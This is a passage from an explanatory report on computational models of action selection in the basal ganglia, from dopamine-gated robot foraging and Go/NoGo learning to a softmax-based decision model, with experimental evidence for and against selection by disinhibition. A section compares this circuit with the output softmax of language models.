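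The robot multiplies each action's motor command by that action's gate value, *e*. If the command is a wheel speed of 8 and *e* is 0.75, a speed of 6 gets through. If *e* is 0, nothing gets through, even if the command is raised to 16. Suppression in this model therefore scales down an action's command instead of subtracting from a total.

The multiplication scales an action's motor command but leaves its salience unchanged. A losing action can still win by becoming more salient, since salience acts through the striatum to lower *y*. The command specifies how the wheels should move, while a separate salience signal determines whether the command reaches them.

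For the outputs in the table above, where *c* is 0.169, the rule opens the gate for feeding to 0.73 when the animal is only hungry. When the animal is almost as thirsty as it is hungry, the gate for feeding opens to just 0.23 and the gates for drinking and escape are shut, so the animal would feed, but weakly. When the shadow appears, the gate for escape opens to 0.84 and the other two shut.

Some anatomical evidence supports using multiplication. Theoretical work suggests that inhibitory synapses on or near a neuron's body scale down its other inputs instead of subtracting from them, and electron microscopy in rats shows that fibres from the substantia nigra end in those places on cells in the colliculus. Prescott and colleagues also cite an experiment in which activating certain nigral cells stopped licking but did not affect blinking or whisking, although the colliculus helps to control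 all three. This is consistent with a separate gate for each action. The rule's linear form is a modelling choice, though, and a real synapse might never shut the route entirely.

### A robot that forages like a rat

A selector that works in theory can fail when its choices change what it senses next. Prescott and colleagues tested theirs in a small wheeled robot with a gripper, whose task imitated the behavior of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. Such a rat keeps to the walls at first, then ventures into the middle, takes food and carries it to a sheltered corner to eat. Small cylinders represented the food, and lit corners represented the nest. The robot had five actions: seeking a wall, following a wall, seeking a cylinder, picking one up and putting one down.

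Each action's salience was a weighted sum of sensor readings and two simulated drives, fear and hunger. Fear decreased with time in the arena, while hunger increased until the robot delivered a cylinder. The experimenters set the weights by hand, so the robot is evidence that the circuit can select actions well when given sensible saliences, but it provides little evidence about how an animal comes to have them.

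This version also included a loop from the output nuclei through the thalamus to the cortex and back to the striatum. When a channel wins, its part of the thalamus is released from inhibition and sends excitation back to the same channel through the loop. This gives the winner an advantage, which helps prevent dithering. In simulations where one of two competitors became active first, the second sometimes needed 176% of the first one's salience to take over.

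With dopamine at an intermediate level (λ between 0.20 and 0.28), the robot avoided the open space and then delivered a cylinder in all 30 trials. Between 89% and 95% of its selections were clean, meaning that one gate was at least 95% open and the others at most 5%. When the researchers tested the same circuit on every combination of two saliences, only 73% to 81% of selections were clean. The circuit selects least cleanly when competitors are strong and closely matched, a situation the robot seldom encountered.

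The robot adds the gated commands together before they reach the wheels, so when two gates are partly open, its movement blends both actions. The circuit selects one action only if it keeps the gates for the losing actions shut, which depends heavily on dopamine.

### Dopamine and ease of switching

In the equations, raising λ increases the inhibition from a channel's D1 cells and reduces the activity of its D2 cells. Both changes lower the output, so gates open more easily. This is what happens to the contest in which feeding has a salience of 0.6, drinking 0.5 and escape 0.1:

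| Dopamine level λ | Gate for feeding | Gate for drinking | Gate for escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |

Without dopamine, the animal does nothing, even though it is both hungry and thirsty. At a dopamine level of 0.4, it feeds at full strength while the command to drink interferes.

Both problems appeared in the robot. At λ = 0.03 it stood still when it had reason to move for an average of 38 seconds per two-minute trial, compared with about 2 seconds at intermediate levels. At λ = 0.12 it moved slowly and often failed to lift its arm after closing the gripper on a cylinder. It then mistook the lowered arm for an obstacle and circled until the trial ended. At high levels, interference from losing actions made it miss the cylinder, look for another and miss again.

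Interference also made the robot switch behaviours more often. The shortest successful run has seven bouts of behaviour. At λ values of 0.40 and 0.43, successful runs averaged about 21 bouts. When the researchers forced the winning gate fully open and the others fully shut, the average fell to about 9. Most of the extra switching therefore came from commands that leaked through from the losing behaviours. For example, while the robot followed a wall, a trace of cylinder-seeking pushed it off course, it lost sight of the wall, and wall-following lost its salience.

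Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how dopamine affects switching between actions. Redgrave and colleagues concluded from animal experiments that moderate increases in dopamine make switching easier and comparable reductions make it harder. They point to a study in which amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, made striatal neurons more responsive to input for a long time, so that a rival action could interrupt more easily. In the model of Mannella and Baldassarre, high dopamine keeps a selected channel open, and a fall in dopamine lets the system switch to another.

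Simulations by Prescott and colleagues suggest that each view could be right over part of the range. As λ rose from a low level, a competing action needed more salience to displace the current winner, because a wider gate sends more feedback through the thalamic loop. Beyond some point, the salience needed fell again, as several channels began to open together and weakened the winner's feedback. The value of λ at which this reversal occurred also depended on salience. Raising dopamine in an experiment might therefore make an animal more or less persistent, depending on its initial dopamine level and how motivated it was.

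### Go, NoGo and learning

The 2001 model takes salience as given. A second influential model, by Michael Frank, explains how experience could change which actions the basal ganglia favour. An online demonstration from Brown University, more than ten years old by its own account, builds up Frank's model in steps, starting with the same default: tonic output from the basal ganglia keeps the thalamus quiet, and the motor cortex produces only noise.

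In Frank's model, the striatum has Go units and NoGo units for each possible response. Go units correspond to D1 cells and release the response through the direct route, while NoGo units correspond to D2 cells and oppose its release through the external pallidum. The model selects the response with the greatest difference between Go and NoGo activity. Its D2 cells oppose particular responses, whereas in the 2001 model they belong to the pathway that regulates selection as a whole.

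The model learns by trial and error from changes in dopamine, without being given the correct response. A good outcome triggers a burst of dopamine, which excites Go units, inhibits NoGo units and strengthens the connections that favoured the response. A bad outcome triggers a dip, which has the opposite effect. After enough practice, the direct connections from stimulus to response are strong enough that the cortex begins to produce a familiar response before the Go signal arrives. The basal ganglia therefore seem to matter most while a behaviour is new.

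The two models also give the subthalamic nucleus different roles. In the 2001 model, its excitation lasts throughout every competition between actions. In Frank's, it acts as a temporary brake on all responses, and the brake is stronger when several responses are active in the cortex at once. In one demonstration, the model is given two cues together, one favouring a response that is rewarded 80% of the time and the other a response that is rewarded 60% of the time. With the subthalamic nucleus intact, the model delays its response and selects the better one. With the nucleus switched off, it prematurely selects the worse one, which happened to become active first.

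In the model, the basal ganglia do not always select a response alone. The model occasionally releases two responses at once. The central mechanism detects the conflict and triggers the brake again. While both responses lack support from the thalamus, a distributed competition in the cortex settles the tie, as mutual inhibition lets one response suppress the other.

The learning rule, in which dopamine bursts strengthen Go and dips strengthen NoGo, is a simplification. In *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity*, Gurney, Humphries and Redgrave (2015) built their model from experiments on brain slices. In those experiments, whether a connection grew stronger or weaker depended on the combination of the type of striatal cell, the level of dopamine, and whether the incoming signal came before or after the cell's own spike. The feedback also arrives long after the command that led to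 it, so their model gives each connection a fading trace of its recent activity on which dopamine can act.

They also used a version of the 2001 model to study what learning should achieve. An action was easiest to select when its D1 cells responded more strongly than its D2 cells, but selection worked best with some D2 activity too. Making the D2 cells more responsive was enough to suppress an action that was no longer rewarded, even if the D1 cells stayed highly active. This would allow an animal to stop doing something without losing what it had learned in favour of doing it.

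### Inhibition removed, inhibition stuck

If the output nuclei hold actions back, silencing them should release behaviour that the animal would normally withhold. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments that removed this inhibition in rats in two ways. One was to inject muscimol, which mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA, into the substantia nigra, so that the nigral cells stopped inhibiting the colliculus. The other was to inject picrotoxin, which blocks GABA, into the colliculus, so that the nigral signals still arrived but had no effect.

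Either way, the rats could not resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they could. Unlike normal rats, they did not get used to repeated touches. Similar treatments caused compulsive orienting eye movements in monkeys.

These experiments come close to removing inhibition without adding any drive, and the results fit the prediction well. The drug removed the inhibition, the touch supplied the drive, and the movement followed the touch. The rats also lost the ability to ignore things, which shows why a selector has to keep most actions inhibited. The experiments don't show that the nigra compares one action with another, because the result would be the same if the nigra only applied inhibition that another part of the brain controlled.

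The opposite fault is inhibition that does not lift. If it affects every channel, the result is akinesia, an inability to start moving. Akinesia is one of the main symptoms of Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum loses much of its dopamine. In the model, this loss corresponds to a very low λ, at which even a strongly motivated action remains inhibited.

Akinesia is not always absolute, though. Prescott and colleagues mention patients who walk more easily when stripes are painted on the floor, and others who move almost normally to escape a fire. Rats that barely move after losing dopamine will swim when dropped into icy water. A closed multiplicative gate should block even a strong command, but in the model an intense stimulus also raises salience, and high salience can partly open the gate even when dopamine is low. Consistent with this, the robot's movements at low dopamine levels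 became more vigorous as its drives grew. But a fire or icy water might also drive movement through brain pathways that bypass the basal ganglia, and the recovery alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

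## The basal ganglia model that computes a softmax

The 2001 model shows how the basal ganglia could release the most salient action, but not whether its way of comparing saliences is a good one. It also leaves out how animals, whose evidence is often noisy, decide when they have seen enough to act. Bogacz and Gurney (2007) addressed both points in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions* by matching the circuit to a statistical test for deciding quickly at a given level of accuracy. In their model, the output of the basal ganglia is the negative logarithm of a softmax probability. Language models also use softmax to turn logits into probabilities.

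### When to stop gathering evidence

Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues (2016), in *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection*, give the example of a rat that hears a series of tones and must press one of two levers for a reward. When the left lever is correct, each tone has a 70% chance of being low and a 30% chance of being high. When the right lever is correct, the chances are reversed. A rat that listens to more tones will be right more often, but it will wait longer for each reward.

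The simplest rule is the race model, in which the rat counts both kinds of tone and acts when either count reaches a fixed number, say five. The rat then acts on the fifth low tone whether it has heard no high tones or four. With no high tones, the left lever is correct with a probability of about 99%, and the rat could safely have stopped earlier. With four, the probability is only 70%, no better than after a single tone.

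Stopping when one count leads the other by enough is more efficient. When low tones lead by three, the left lever has about a 93% probability of being correct, whether the count is three to none or eight to five. This rule is the sequential probability ratio test. After each tone, it divides the probability of the whole series if the left lever is correct by its probability if the right lever is correct, and it stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Each low tone multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3 and each high tone divides it by the same amount, so only the lead matters. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rate reaches a decision sooner on average.

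Animals seem to use something closer to the lead than to the separate counts. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches dots, some drifting left or right and the rest moving at random, and moves its eyes in the direction of the drift. *Optimal decision-making theories* (Bogacz, 2009) describes a version in which researchers stimulated neurons that respond to motion in one direction. The monkeys chose that direction faster but took longer to choose the other, a delay that a race between independent counts would not produce.

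### More than two alternatives

With three or more alternatives there is no single lead to follow, so the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test calculates the probability *P*ᵢ that each alternative *i* is correct, given all the evidence so far. It stops when any of these probabilities passes a threshold. This is the same as the two-way test when there are two alternatives, but the guarantee is weaker when there are more, because the decision time approaches the minimum only as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

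Bogacz and Gurney assume that each alternative has its own stream of evidence, which varies around an average in a bell-shaped distribution, and that the correct alternative's stream has the highest average. If all the alternatives are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

*P*ᵢ = P(evidence | *i*) / Σₖ P(evidence | *k*)

where Σₖ means the sum over all alternatives. For bell-shaped noise, the logarithm of P(evidence | *i*) equals a term that is the same for every alternative plus *y*ᵢ, the accumulated evidence for *i* multiplied by a fixed gain. The common term cancels, which leaves

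*P*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ)

This is the softmax function. Here *y*ᵢ is the salience of action *i*, whereas in the equations of the 2001 model it is the output. The gain is the difference between the higher and lower averages, divided by the variance of the noise, so a given amount of evidence adds more to salience when it is reliable.

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives ln *P*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ). The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so Bogacz and Gurney reversed the sign:

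OUTᵢ = −*y*ᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ)

OUTᵢ is therefore −ln *P*ᵢ, so an action with a high probability has a low output. Acting when a probability rises above 90% is the same as acting when an output falls below about 0.105, which matches release by disinhibition. Before any evidence arrives, every salience is zero and each of *N* actions has an output of ln *N*, or about 2.3 for ten actions, so all of them start out inhibited.

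The second term in the formula is the same for every action, and it rises when several actions have strong support. If the saliences are 3, 0 and 0, the term is 3.09, and the leading action has a probability of 91%. If they are 3, 3 and 3, the term is 4.10, and each action has a probability of 33%. Bogacz calls this term Conflict. The subthalamic nucleus also makes responding harder when responses conflict in Frank's model, but the 2007 formula gives the amount.

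### Where the two terms come from

In the model, cortical areas accumulate the evidence and send *y*ᵢ to the basal ganglia. The fibres leaving the cortex are excitatory, so they cannot supply the minus sign. The D1 cells of the striatum supply it by passing an inhibitory copy of the salience to the output nuclei.

The shared term needs a source of excitation that reaches every channel, which fits the subthalamic nucleus. Its cells would have to respond exponentially to their input, and its widely spread connections would then add up the results. The logarithm comes from feedback between this nucleus and the external pallidum. Let *t*ᵢ be the activity of the subthalamic cells in channel *i*, *T* their total over all channels, and *g* the inhibition that the external pallidum returns:

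- Subthalamic nucleus: *t*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ − *g*)
- External pallidum: *g* = *T* − ln *T*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *t*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ) × *T* × exp(−*T*). Adding this up over all channels gives *T* = *T* × exp(−*T*) × Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ). The *T* on each side cancels, so exp(*T*) = Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ), and

*T* = ln Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ)

The output nuclei then only have to subtract the inhibition *y*ᵢ from the excitation *T*.

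The 2001 model has the same arrangement, with shared excitation opposing each channel's own inhibition. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (2021), Humphries and Gurney recall that Bogacz noticed the earlier circuit could carry out the test. The main change is in how the cells respond, since their responses were linear in the 2001 model and the test needs an exponential and a logarithm.

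The derivation leaves out the D2 cells and the link from the external pallidum to the output nuclei. Bogacz and Gurney show that the full circuit can still compute the same formula, but only if its connection strengths satisfy two exact equations, which a real circuit could at best approximate. They also limit the model to well-practised tasks, and suggest that the omitted links matter more while an animal is learning.

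### How a runner-up gains from a rival's loss

Suppose three actions have saliences of 3, 2 and 1, and something then takes 1.5 from the first:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience before | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Output before | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Salience after | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Output after | 1.18 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Probability after | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

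If the circuit releases any action whose output is below 0.7 (a probability of about 50%), it releases the first action before the change and the second one afterwards. The second action's salience is still 2, but the shared excitation has fallen from 3.41 to 2.68, which lowers the action's output by the same amount. In a race, the second action would be no closer to the threshold than before.

The third action also becomes more probable. The second remains about 2.7 times as probable as the third, because softmax splits the first action's lost probability between them in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

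Weakening the strongest competitor in the softmax circuit strengthens the others, as it would under mutual inhibition, even though the circuit has no inhibitory links between competitors. An experimenter who weakens one competitor and sees another rise therefore can't conclude that the first had been inhibiting the second.

Even the most probable action is released only if it passes the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%, the second action would be the most probable after the change, but the circuit would release nothing until more evidence arrived.

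### Testing the exponential

Bogacz and Gurney derived the exponential response from the test and the anatomy, without using measurements of how subthalamic cells fire, so such measurements could be used to check the model. The prediction was risky because few neurons are known to respond exponentially. They fitted an exponential curve to published recordings from each of seven subthalamic neurons, in which experimenters had injected current and counted spikes. The curves fitted well up to about 135 spikes per second.

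Above 135 spikes per second, the responses level off, so the full curve looks more S-shaped. Bogacz acknowledges that every S-shaped curve has a part that rises roughly exponentially, but replies that in most neurons this part would cover a much smaller range, whereas 135 spikes per second is about as fast as these cells fire in people making choices. The exponential fit is therefore more than a coincidence, but the sample is only seven neurons, and injected current is simpler than the mixture of signals a cell receives in a working brain.

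The prediction for the external pallidum is less well supported. For large values of *T*, the required response *T* − ln *T* is nearly a straight line, and Bogacz and Gurney cited pallidal cells with roughly linear responses. Bogacz and colleagues later examined the range that matters for decisions, where the required curve first dips and then rises more and more steeply. Measured pallidal responses mostly rise in a straight line or flatten out, so a single type of cell is unlikely to produce the required curve.

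The researchers proposed that two types of pallidal cell compute the function together, with arkypallidal cells correcting the response of the cells that project back to the subthalamic nucleus. They built a network from the measured responses of 18 cells of each type and let a computer adjust 57 connection strengths. All 100 runs came close to the required curve. However, the researchers had expected the two types to differ in how linear their responses were, and they did not. The result shows that the pallidum could compute the function, but it is weak evidence that it does, because the network had so many adjustable strengths.

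### Speed with ten alternatives

Bogacz and Gurney also compared the models' speed in simulations. They set each model's threshold so that it made errors in 1% of decisions, and used values for the strength and noise of the evidence from a human participant in an earlier experiment. With ten alternatives, the race model took 676 milliseconds on average. A model by Usher and McClelland, in which the accumulators inhibit one another, took 628 milliseconds. The basal ganglia model took 607 milliseconds, even with the pallidum's response simplified to be linear and the other settings at their defaults. A search for better settings reduced this to 545 milliseconds.

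At the default settings, the advantage over mutual inhibition is only about 3%, and it depends on an idealised circuit. In *Sequential tests and biologically grounded multi-alternative decision making*, Caballero, Lepora and Gurney (2011) point out that the 2007 model had no delays between cells and that its cells responded instantly. When they gave the cells the response times of resting neurons, the model needed about twice as many samples of evidence. With response times one-fifth as long, closer to those of active neurons, the increase was only 4%. A fair comparison would have to slow the rival models in the same way.

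In *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain*, Caballero, Humphries and Gurney (2018) fed a later version of the model with simulated spikes based on recordings from the monkey visual cortex. Given all the information in those spikes, the model usually decided faster than monkeys watching the moving dots. The researchers then removed enough information for the model to match the monkeys' reaction times on correct trials. The model also came close to the monkeys' longer reaction times on errors, which the researchers had not used to set how much to remove. The monkeys' brains may therefore run a similar test on poorer evidence, but matching reaction times can't show that the test runs in the basal ganglia.

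### Competition in the cortex as well

In the simplest version of the model, the cortex only adds up evidence, and all the competition takes place in the basal ganglia. This version must be incomplete, because cortical neurons that represent a losing choice reduce their firing as the decision develops, which suggests that something in the cortex inhibits them.

Bogacz and Gurney showed that inhibition within the cortex need not disturb the selector if it subtracts the same amount *c* from every salience. The shared term ln Σₖ exp(*y*ₖ) then also falls by *c*, and the two changes cancel in every output. Saliences of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 therefore give the same outputs as 3, 2 and 1. Usher and McClelland's network produces this equal inhibition when its accumulators' leak rate matches the strength of their inhibition. Adding this inhibition to the model left the decision times unchanged.

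Mutual inhibition and a central selector can therefore operate in the same brain, and in this case behaviour would not reveal whether the cortical competition was present. The result depends on the inhibition being equal for all competitors. If one action inhibited a particular rival more than the others, the outputs would change. A suitably tuned cortical network can also run the optimal test alone when there are two alternatives, so the argument that the basal ganglia are needed is strongest for three or more.

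The model of Caballero and colleagues spreads the computation more widely. The cortex adds new evidence, the basal ganglia convert the totals into probabilities, and the thalamus returns the probabilities to the cortex as the starting point for the next round. The researchers call the mechanism distributed because evidence accumulates around the whole loop. But the alternatives compete in the basal ganglia, and the threshold applies to basal ganglia output, so the basal ganglia are still a central selector in Redgrave and colleagues' sense.

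### The same formula at the end of a language model

If *y*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* in a language model, then *P*ᵢ is the probability of that token, and OUTᵢ is the quantity that training reduces for the token that came next in the text. The saliences in the table above could be the logits of three words, with an attention head subtracting 1.5 from the highest, much as a head lowered the logit of "love" and made "war" the top prediction. Bogacz and Gurney do not discuss language models, and the comparison is this report's own.

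Both systems use softmax, but the basal ganglia model releases no action until a probability passes the threshold, while a language model produces a token after every pass, whether the leading candidate has a probability of 99% or 9%. The language model also can't gather more evidence before choosing that token, because its number of layers is fixed. It can postpone an answer by writing out its reasoning first, but each token of that reasoning is also chosen through softmax without a threshold.

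In a language model, softmax only assigns probabilities, and a separate procedure then picks the token. If that procedure samples at random from these probabilities, it will pick the runner-up in the first half of the table about a quarter of the time. In the basal ganglia model, the randomness comes from the evidence, not from the release itself. The version with a loop also returns the probabilities of all the alternatives to the cortex, whereas a language model feeds back only the chosen token.

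Softmax in a language model is a fixed function, whereas cells in the brain can change how they respond. But earlier components of the language model can adjust how sharply softmax separates the candidates. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly along directions with little effect on the logits. They act through the rescaling of the residual stream just before the logits, which changes the model's confidence but not the token it predicts. For instance, halving logits of 3, 2 and 1 would lower the top candidate's probability from 67% to 51% and keep the order the same. The gain in the basal ganglia model has a similar effect on the probabilities. Bogacz and Gurney found that setting it too low slowed decisions, but setting it too high did not.

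### Does the output softmax select?

The output softmax can reasonably be called a central selector. It receives a logit from every candidate token, each probability depends on all of the logits, and no token can be selected without passing through it. It is also a separate module, since an engineer could remove it without changing the logits. Bogacz and colleagues attribute the competition between actions to this same normalisation, in which support for each candidate counts against the others. If the formula makes the basal ganglia a central switch, it seems arbitrary not to call the softmax one too.

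The argument against treating softmax as a language model's selection mechanism is that many systems can run without random sampling and pick the most probable token, which always has the largest logit, so removing softmax would not change the text. Normalisation doesn't change the order of the candidates in the basal ganglia model either, but there it determines when an action goes ahead, and removing it would turn the test into a race between the candidates. A language model involves no such decision about timing. With random sampling, softmax does affect the text because it sets each token's probability, but the random draw selects the token.

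Softmax also doesn't block the losing tokens, which keep some chance of appearing. It doesn't feed back to the components that supplied the logits, which have already run for that token.

Softmax and the sampling procedure together form a central selector, but only among words. Softmax receives one total for each word, and it treats a logit of 2 the same whether it came from a single head or from contributions of 5 and −3. Any competition between components has already affected those totals, so a selector that chooses between components would have to lie earlier in the network.

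## Experimental evidence for and against selection by disinhibition

The 2001 and 2007 models show that a circuit like the basal ganglia could select actions, but not that the basal ganglia do. The value of a comparison with language models depends on how accurate the underlying account of the brain is.

Redgrave and colleagues' 1999 proposal combines claims that could be true or false independently. It holds that output neurons keep actions under tonic inhibition and that an action goes ahead when this inhibition lifts. It also holds that competitors from distant parts of the brain meet in the basal ganglia, which select one decisively. If the cortex chose an action and the basal ganglia only released it, the claims about inhibition would be right but the claim about a central selector would be wrong.

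### Both pathways active at once

In the simplest account of the striatum, D1 cells promote an action and D2 cells oppose it, so when an animal starts to move, its D1 cells should be active and its D2 cells quiet. Cui and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation* by measuring each cell type separately in mice, using a protein that glows when neurons are active. Both types became more active as the mice started an action. Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, cite seven other studies with similar results.

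This counts against the simplest account, but not against selection. In what Li and Jin call the co-activation model, D1 cells release the wanted action while D2 cells suppress its competitors, so both should be active. The 2001 model also predicts activity in both groups, because salience excites both. With a salience of 0.6 and a dopamine level of 0.2, its equations give an output of 0.52 for the D1 cells and 0.28 for the D2 cells. In the *Basal ganglia* chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues treat D1 activity as support for an action and D2 activity as opposition to the same action. A winning action can then have strong opposition, as long as its support is stronger.

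Li and Jin studied what the D2 cells contribute. They trained mice to judge how long two levers stayed out of reach. The left lever gave a reward if the levers returned after 2 seconds, and the right lever did if they returned after 8 seconds. After 14 days the mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On 8-second trials they went to the left lever first and crossed to the right after about 4 seconds, which let the researchers observe a change of choice without any outside signal. Two groups of output neurons changed their firing in opposite ways, and the difference between them correlated with the mice's choices at 0.98.

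The researchers then altered the D2 cells. In two of the experiments they used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. The "Go/NoGo" model in this table is the one in which D2 cells oppose the wanted action:

| Change to the D2 cells | Effect on choices | Model that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting them with light | Better | Go/NoGo |
| Exciting them with light | Worse | Go/NoGo |
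| Destroying them | Worse | Co-activation |

Neither model predicts all three results. Li and Jin therefore proposed a "triple-control" model, in which D1 cells control the output for the wanted action and two groups of D2 cells push the output in opposite directions. The overall effect of D2 activity then follows an inverted U. All three results fit if normal activity lies slightly past the peak, because a modest reduction would improve choices while an increase or complete loss would make them worse.

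This model refines selection by disinhibition, since the D1 cells keep their role. Li and Jin designed it to reconcile these results, so it needs to be tested on new data. They acknowledge that nobody has yet mapped the D2 cells' connections in enough detail to settle what those cells do.

The two pathways differ more in activity when an animal has to keep still. Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover how the brain keeps the urge to act in check* (2022) describes an experiment from Joe Paton's laboratory in which mice judged whether the gap between two tones was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. They had to stay still until the second tone, even if they already knew the answer. While the mice moved, both pathways were similarly active. While they waited, the indirect pathway was more active than the direct pathway, and its activity kept rising. When the researchers inhibited the indirect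 pathway, the mice moved too early more often.

This supports the idea that the basal ganglia actively hold actions back, but it fits less well with a single selector. Inhibiting the direct pathway in the same part of the striatum had almost no effect, so the urge to move had to come from elsewhere. A computational model suggested the dorsomedial striatum, and inhibiting the direct pathway there changed the mice's behaviour. Paton concluded that several circuits may constantly compete over the next action. A defender of the 1999 proposal could answer that Redgrave and colleagues expected a hierarchy of selections, and that both circuits lie within the basal ganglia.

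In monkeys the two pathways are hardly separate, because more than 80% of striatal neurons send fibres along both. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, tested whether such a circuit could still select actions. They set the connections in their simulation from anatomy and from recordings of the brain at rest, without assuming anything about the circuit's function, and the simulated circuit did select actions. Disrupting parts of it showed that selection depended on the combination of focused inhibition and widespread excitation, and also on inhibition within the striatum. This is one of the better defences of the theory, because they had not tuned the circuit to select. It shows that the wiring suits selection, though an animal might still use it for something else.

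### Output neurons that fire faster

The output of the basal ganglia provides a more direct test. Many output neurons fire faster when an animal moves, although one might expect them to go quiet if movement depends on disinhibition. Humphries lists eight studies that found such increases and argues that theories based on disinhibition cannot explain them.

That is true of a theory in which each output neuron is either on or off, but not of the 2001 model, in which the losing actions' channels increase their output. With ten channels, one could pause while nine fired faster. The model's stricter prediction is that the same neuron should pause for its own action and fire faster for competing ones.

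In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) recorded 646 tonically active neurons in the output part of the substantia nigra of 17 mice. During the recordings, the mice reached through a slit, grasped a food pellet, pulled it back and handled it. The researchers divided this task into nine time windows and found that 629 of the neurons changed their firing. Of those, 72% fired more slowly in at least one window, 88% fired faster in at least one, and 60% did both. Many neurons that paused during reaching fired faster during handling, and others did the reverse.

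The changes followed individual movements instead of the whole sequence. Neurons that paused during the reach paused for longer when the reach took longer. If a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the pattern repeated. If it gave up before reaching the pellet, neurons that normally paused at the start of the retraction did not pause.

About 28% of the responsive neurons showed only increases in firing rate. They might have been suppressing movements that the task never required, such as walking, but recordings from this task alone cannot confirm that.

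To test cause and effect, Falasconi and colleagues also trained mice to press a lever within 1.5 seconds of a flash of light. On about half of the trials, they used optogenetics to make output neurons fire faster just after the flash. The mice pressed later or not at all. In seven mice with simultaneous recordings, the delay grew with the duration of the extra firing, which accounted for 89% of the variation in delay between animals. When a mouse pressed despite the stimulation, the neurons that normally paused for a press still paused.

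In a few cases the researchers recorded an output neuron together with a midbrain neuron it appeared to inhibit. The midbrain neuron fired faster during the output neuron's pause. However, the timing of the two changes varied, so the researchers suggested that the midbrain neuron's excitation comes from other sources, including the cortex. This agrees with the original idea that disinhibition permits a movement without driving it.

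These experiments support release by disinhibition, together with active suppression of other movements. They provide less evidence about selection, because the mice had only one pellet or one lever and no rival option. *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra* (Yoshida and Hikosaka, 2025) comes closer to testing a choice. In the task described in the study's 2024 preprint, three macaques accepted or rejected targets that appeared one after another. Output neurons fired more slowly when a monkey accepted a target and faster when it rejected one. The researchers also found causal evidence that suppression depended on excitatory inputs to these neurons.

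In the 2001 model, the subthalamic nucleus supplies all the excitation to the output neurons. In *Motor cortex directly excites the substantia nigra pars reticulata*, Thompson, Wekwejt and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in two motor areas of the mouse cortex also connect directly to output neurons and can make them fire much faster. The two areas reach different groups of output neurons, and inhibiting the two groups changed the mice's spontaneous behaviour in opposite ways. The cortex may therefore be able to strengthen the inhibition of particular actions without using the shared excitation that the 2001 model relies on to compare actions.

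### When silencing the output stops the movement

*Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict release by disinhibition. In mice trained to reach for drops of water, the average activity of nigral output neurons rose during the reach. When these neurons were silenced with light for 4 seconds, the mice reached less often and more slowly. Silencing them for 12.5 milliseconds interrupted a reach already under way. Exciting them made several parts of the movement faster and did not reduce the mice's success.

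The first result is weaker evidence against the selection models than it seems, because silencing all the output neurons would open every gate, including those for movements that interfere with the reach. The robot described by Prescott and colleagues failed in a similar way at high dopamine levels, and rats with a silenced nigra turned compulsively towards any touch. Recordings from the arm muscles could test this explanation, since opposing muscles should contract together if many gates open at once.

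The effect of excitation is harder to explain. In disinhibition models, more basal ganglia output suppresses movement, yet the mice moved faster. This result also conflicts with the delayed lever presses that Falasconi and colleagues observed. The two studies used different tasks and stimulated different sets of neurons, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Light might also have excited some output neurons that then inhibited their neighbours, reducing the total output of the nucleus. Ruan and Yin tried to rule this out with chemogenetics, which uses a drug that acts only on cells carrying an introduced receptor and probably affects the nucleus more evenly than light does. Exciting the neurons this way again made movement faster. Inhibiting the neurons with a drug made movements slower and smaller, and the mice needed more attempts, though they still succeeded as often.

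Another possibility is that some output neurons inhibit cells that themselves inhibit movement, so more firing by these output neurons would release a movement. Ruan and Yin say that their data can't exclude this, and Falasconi and colleagues note that the brainstem contains inhibitory neurons. If this explanation is right, selection could still work by disinhibition, but nobody could tell from an output neuron's firing alone whether it was permitting or preventing a movement.

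The groups also disagree about timing. Falasconi and colleagues found that activity in the nigra and its targets began to change at statistically indistinguishable times before a reach, which they took as a sign that the nigra influences its targets. Ruan and Yin argue that disinhibition requires a delay, because the inhibition has to lift before the target can respond. But in the connected pair that Falasconi and colleagues illustrate, a spike in the output neuron inhibited its target within 2 milliseconds. A delay that short would be hard to see among changes spread over half a second, so the timing is weak evidence for either side.

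Ruan and Yin suggest that output neurons help sustain a motor command that would otherwise fade, which could explain why a pause in their firing interrupts a reach and extra firing speeds it up. They call this speculative. Their results, reported in a preprint, are currently the strongest evidence against simple disinhibition.

### Choosing, committing and shaping a movement

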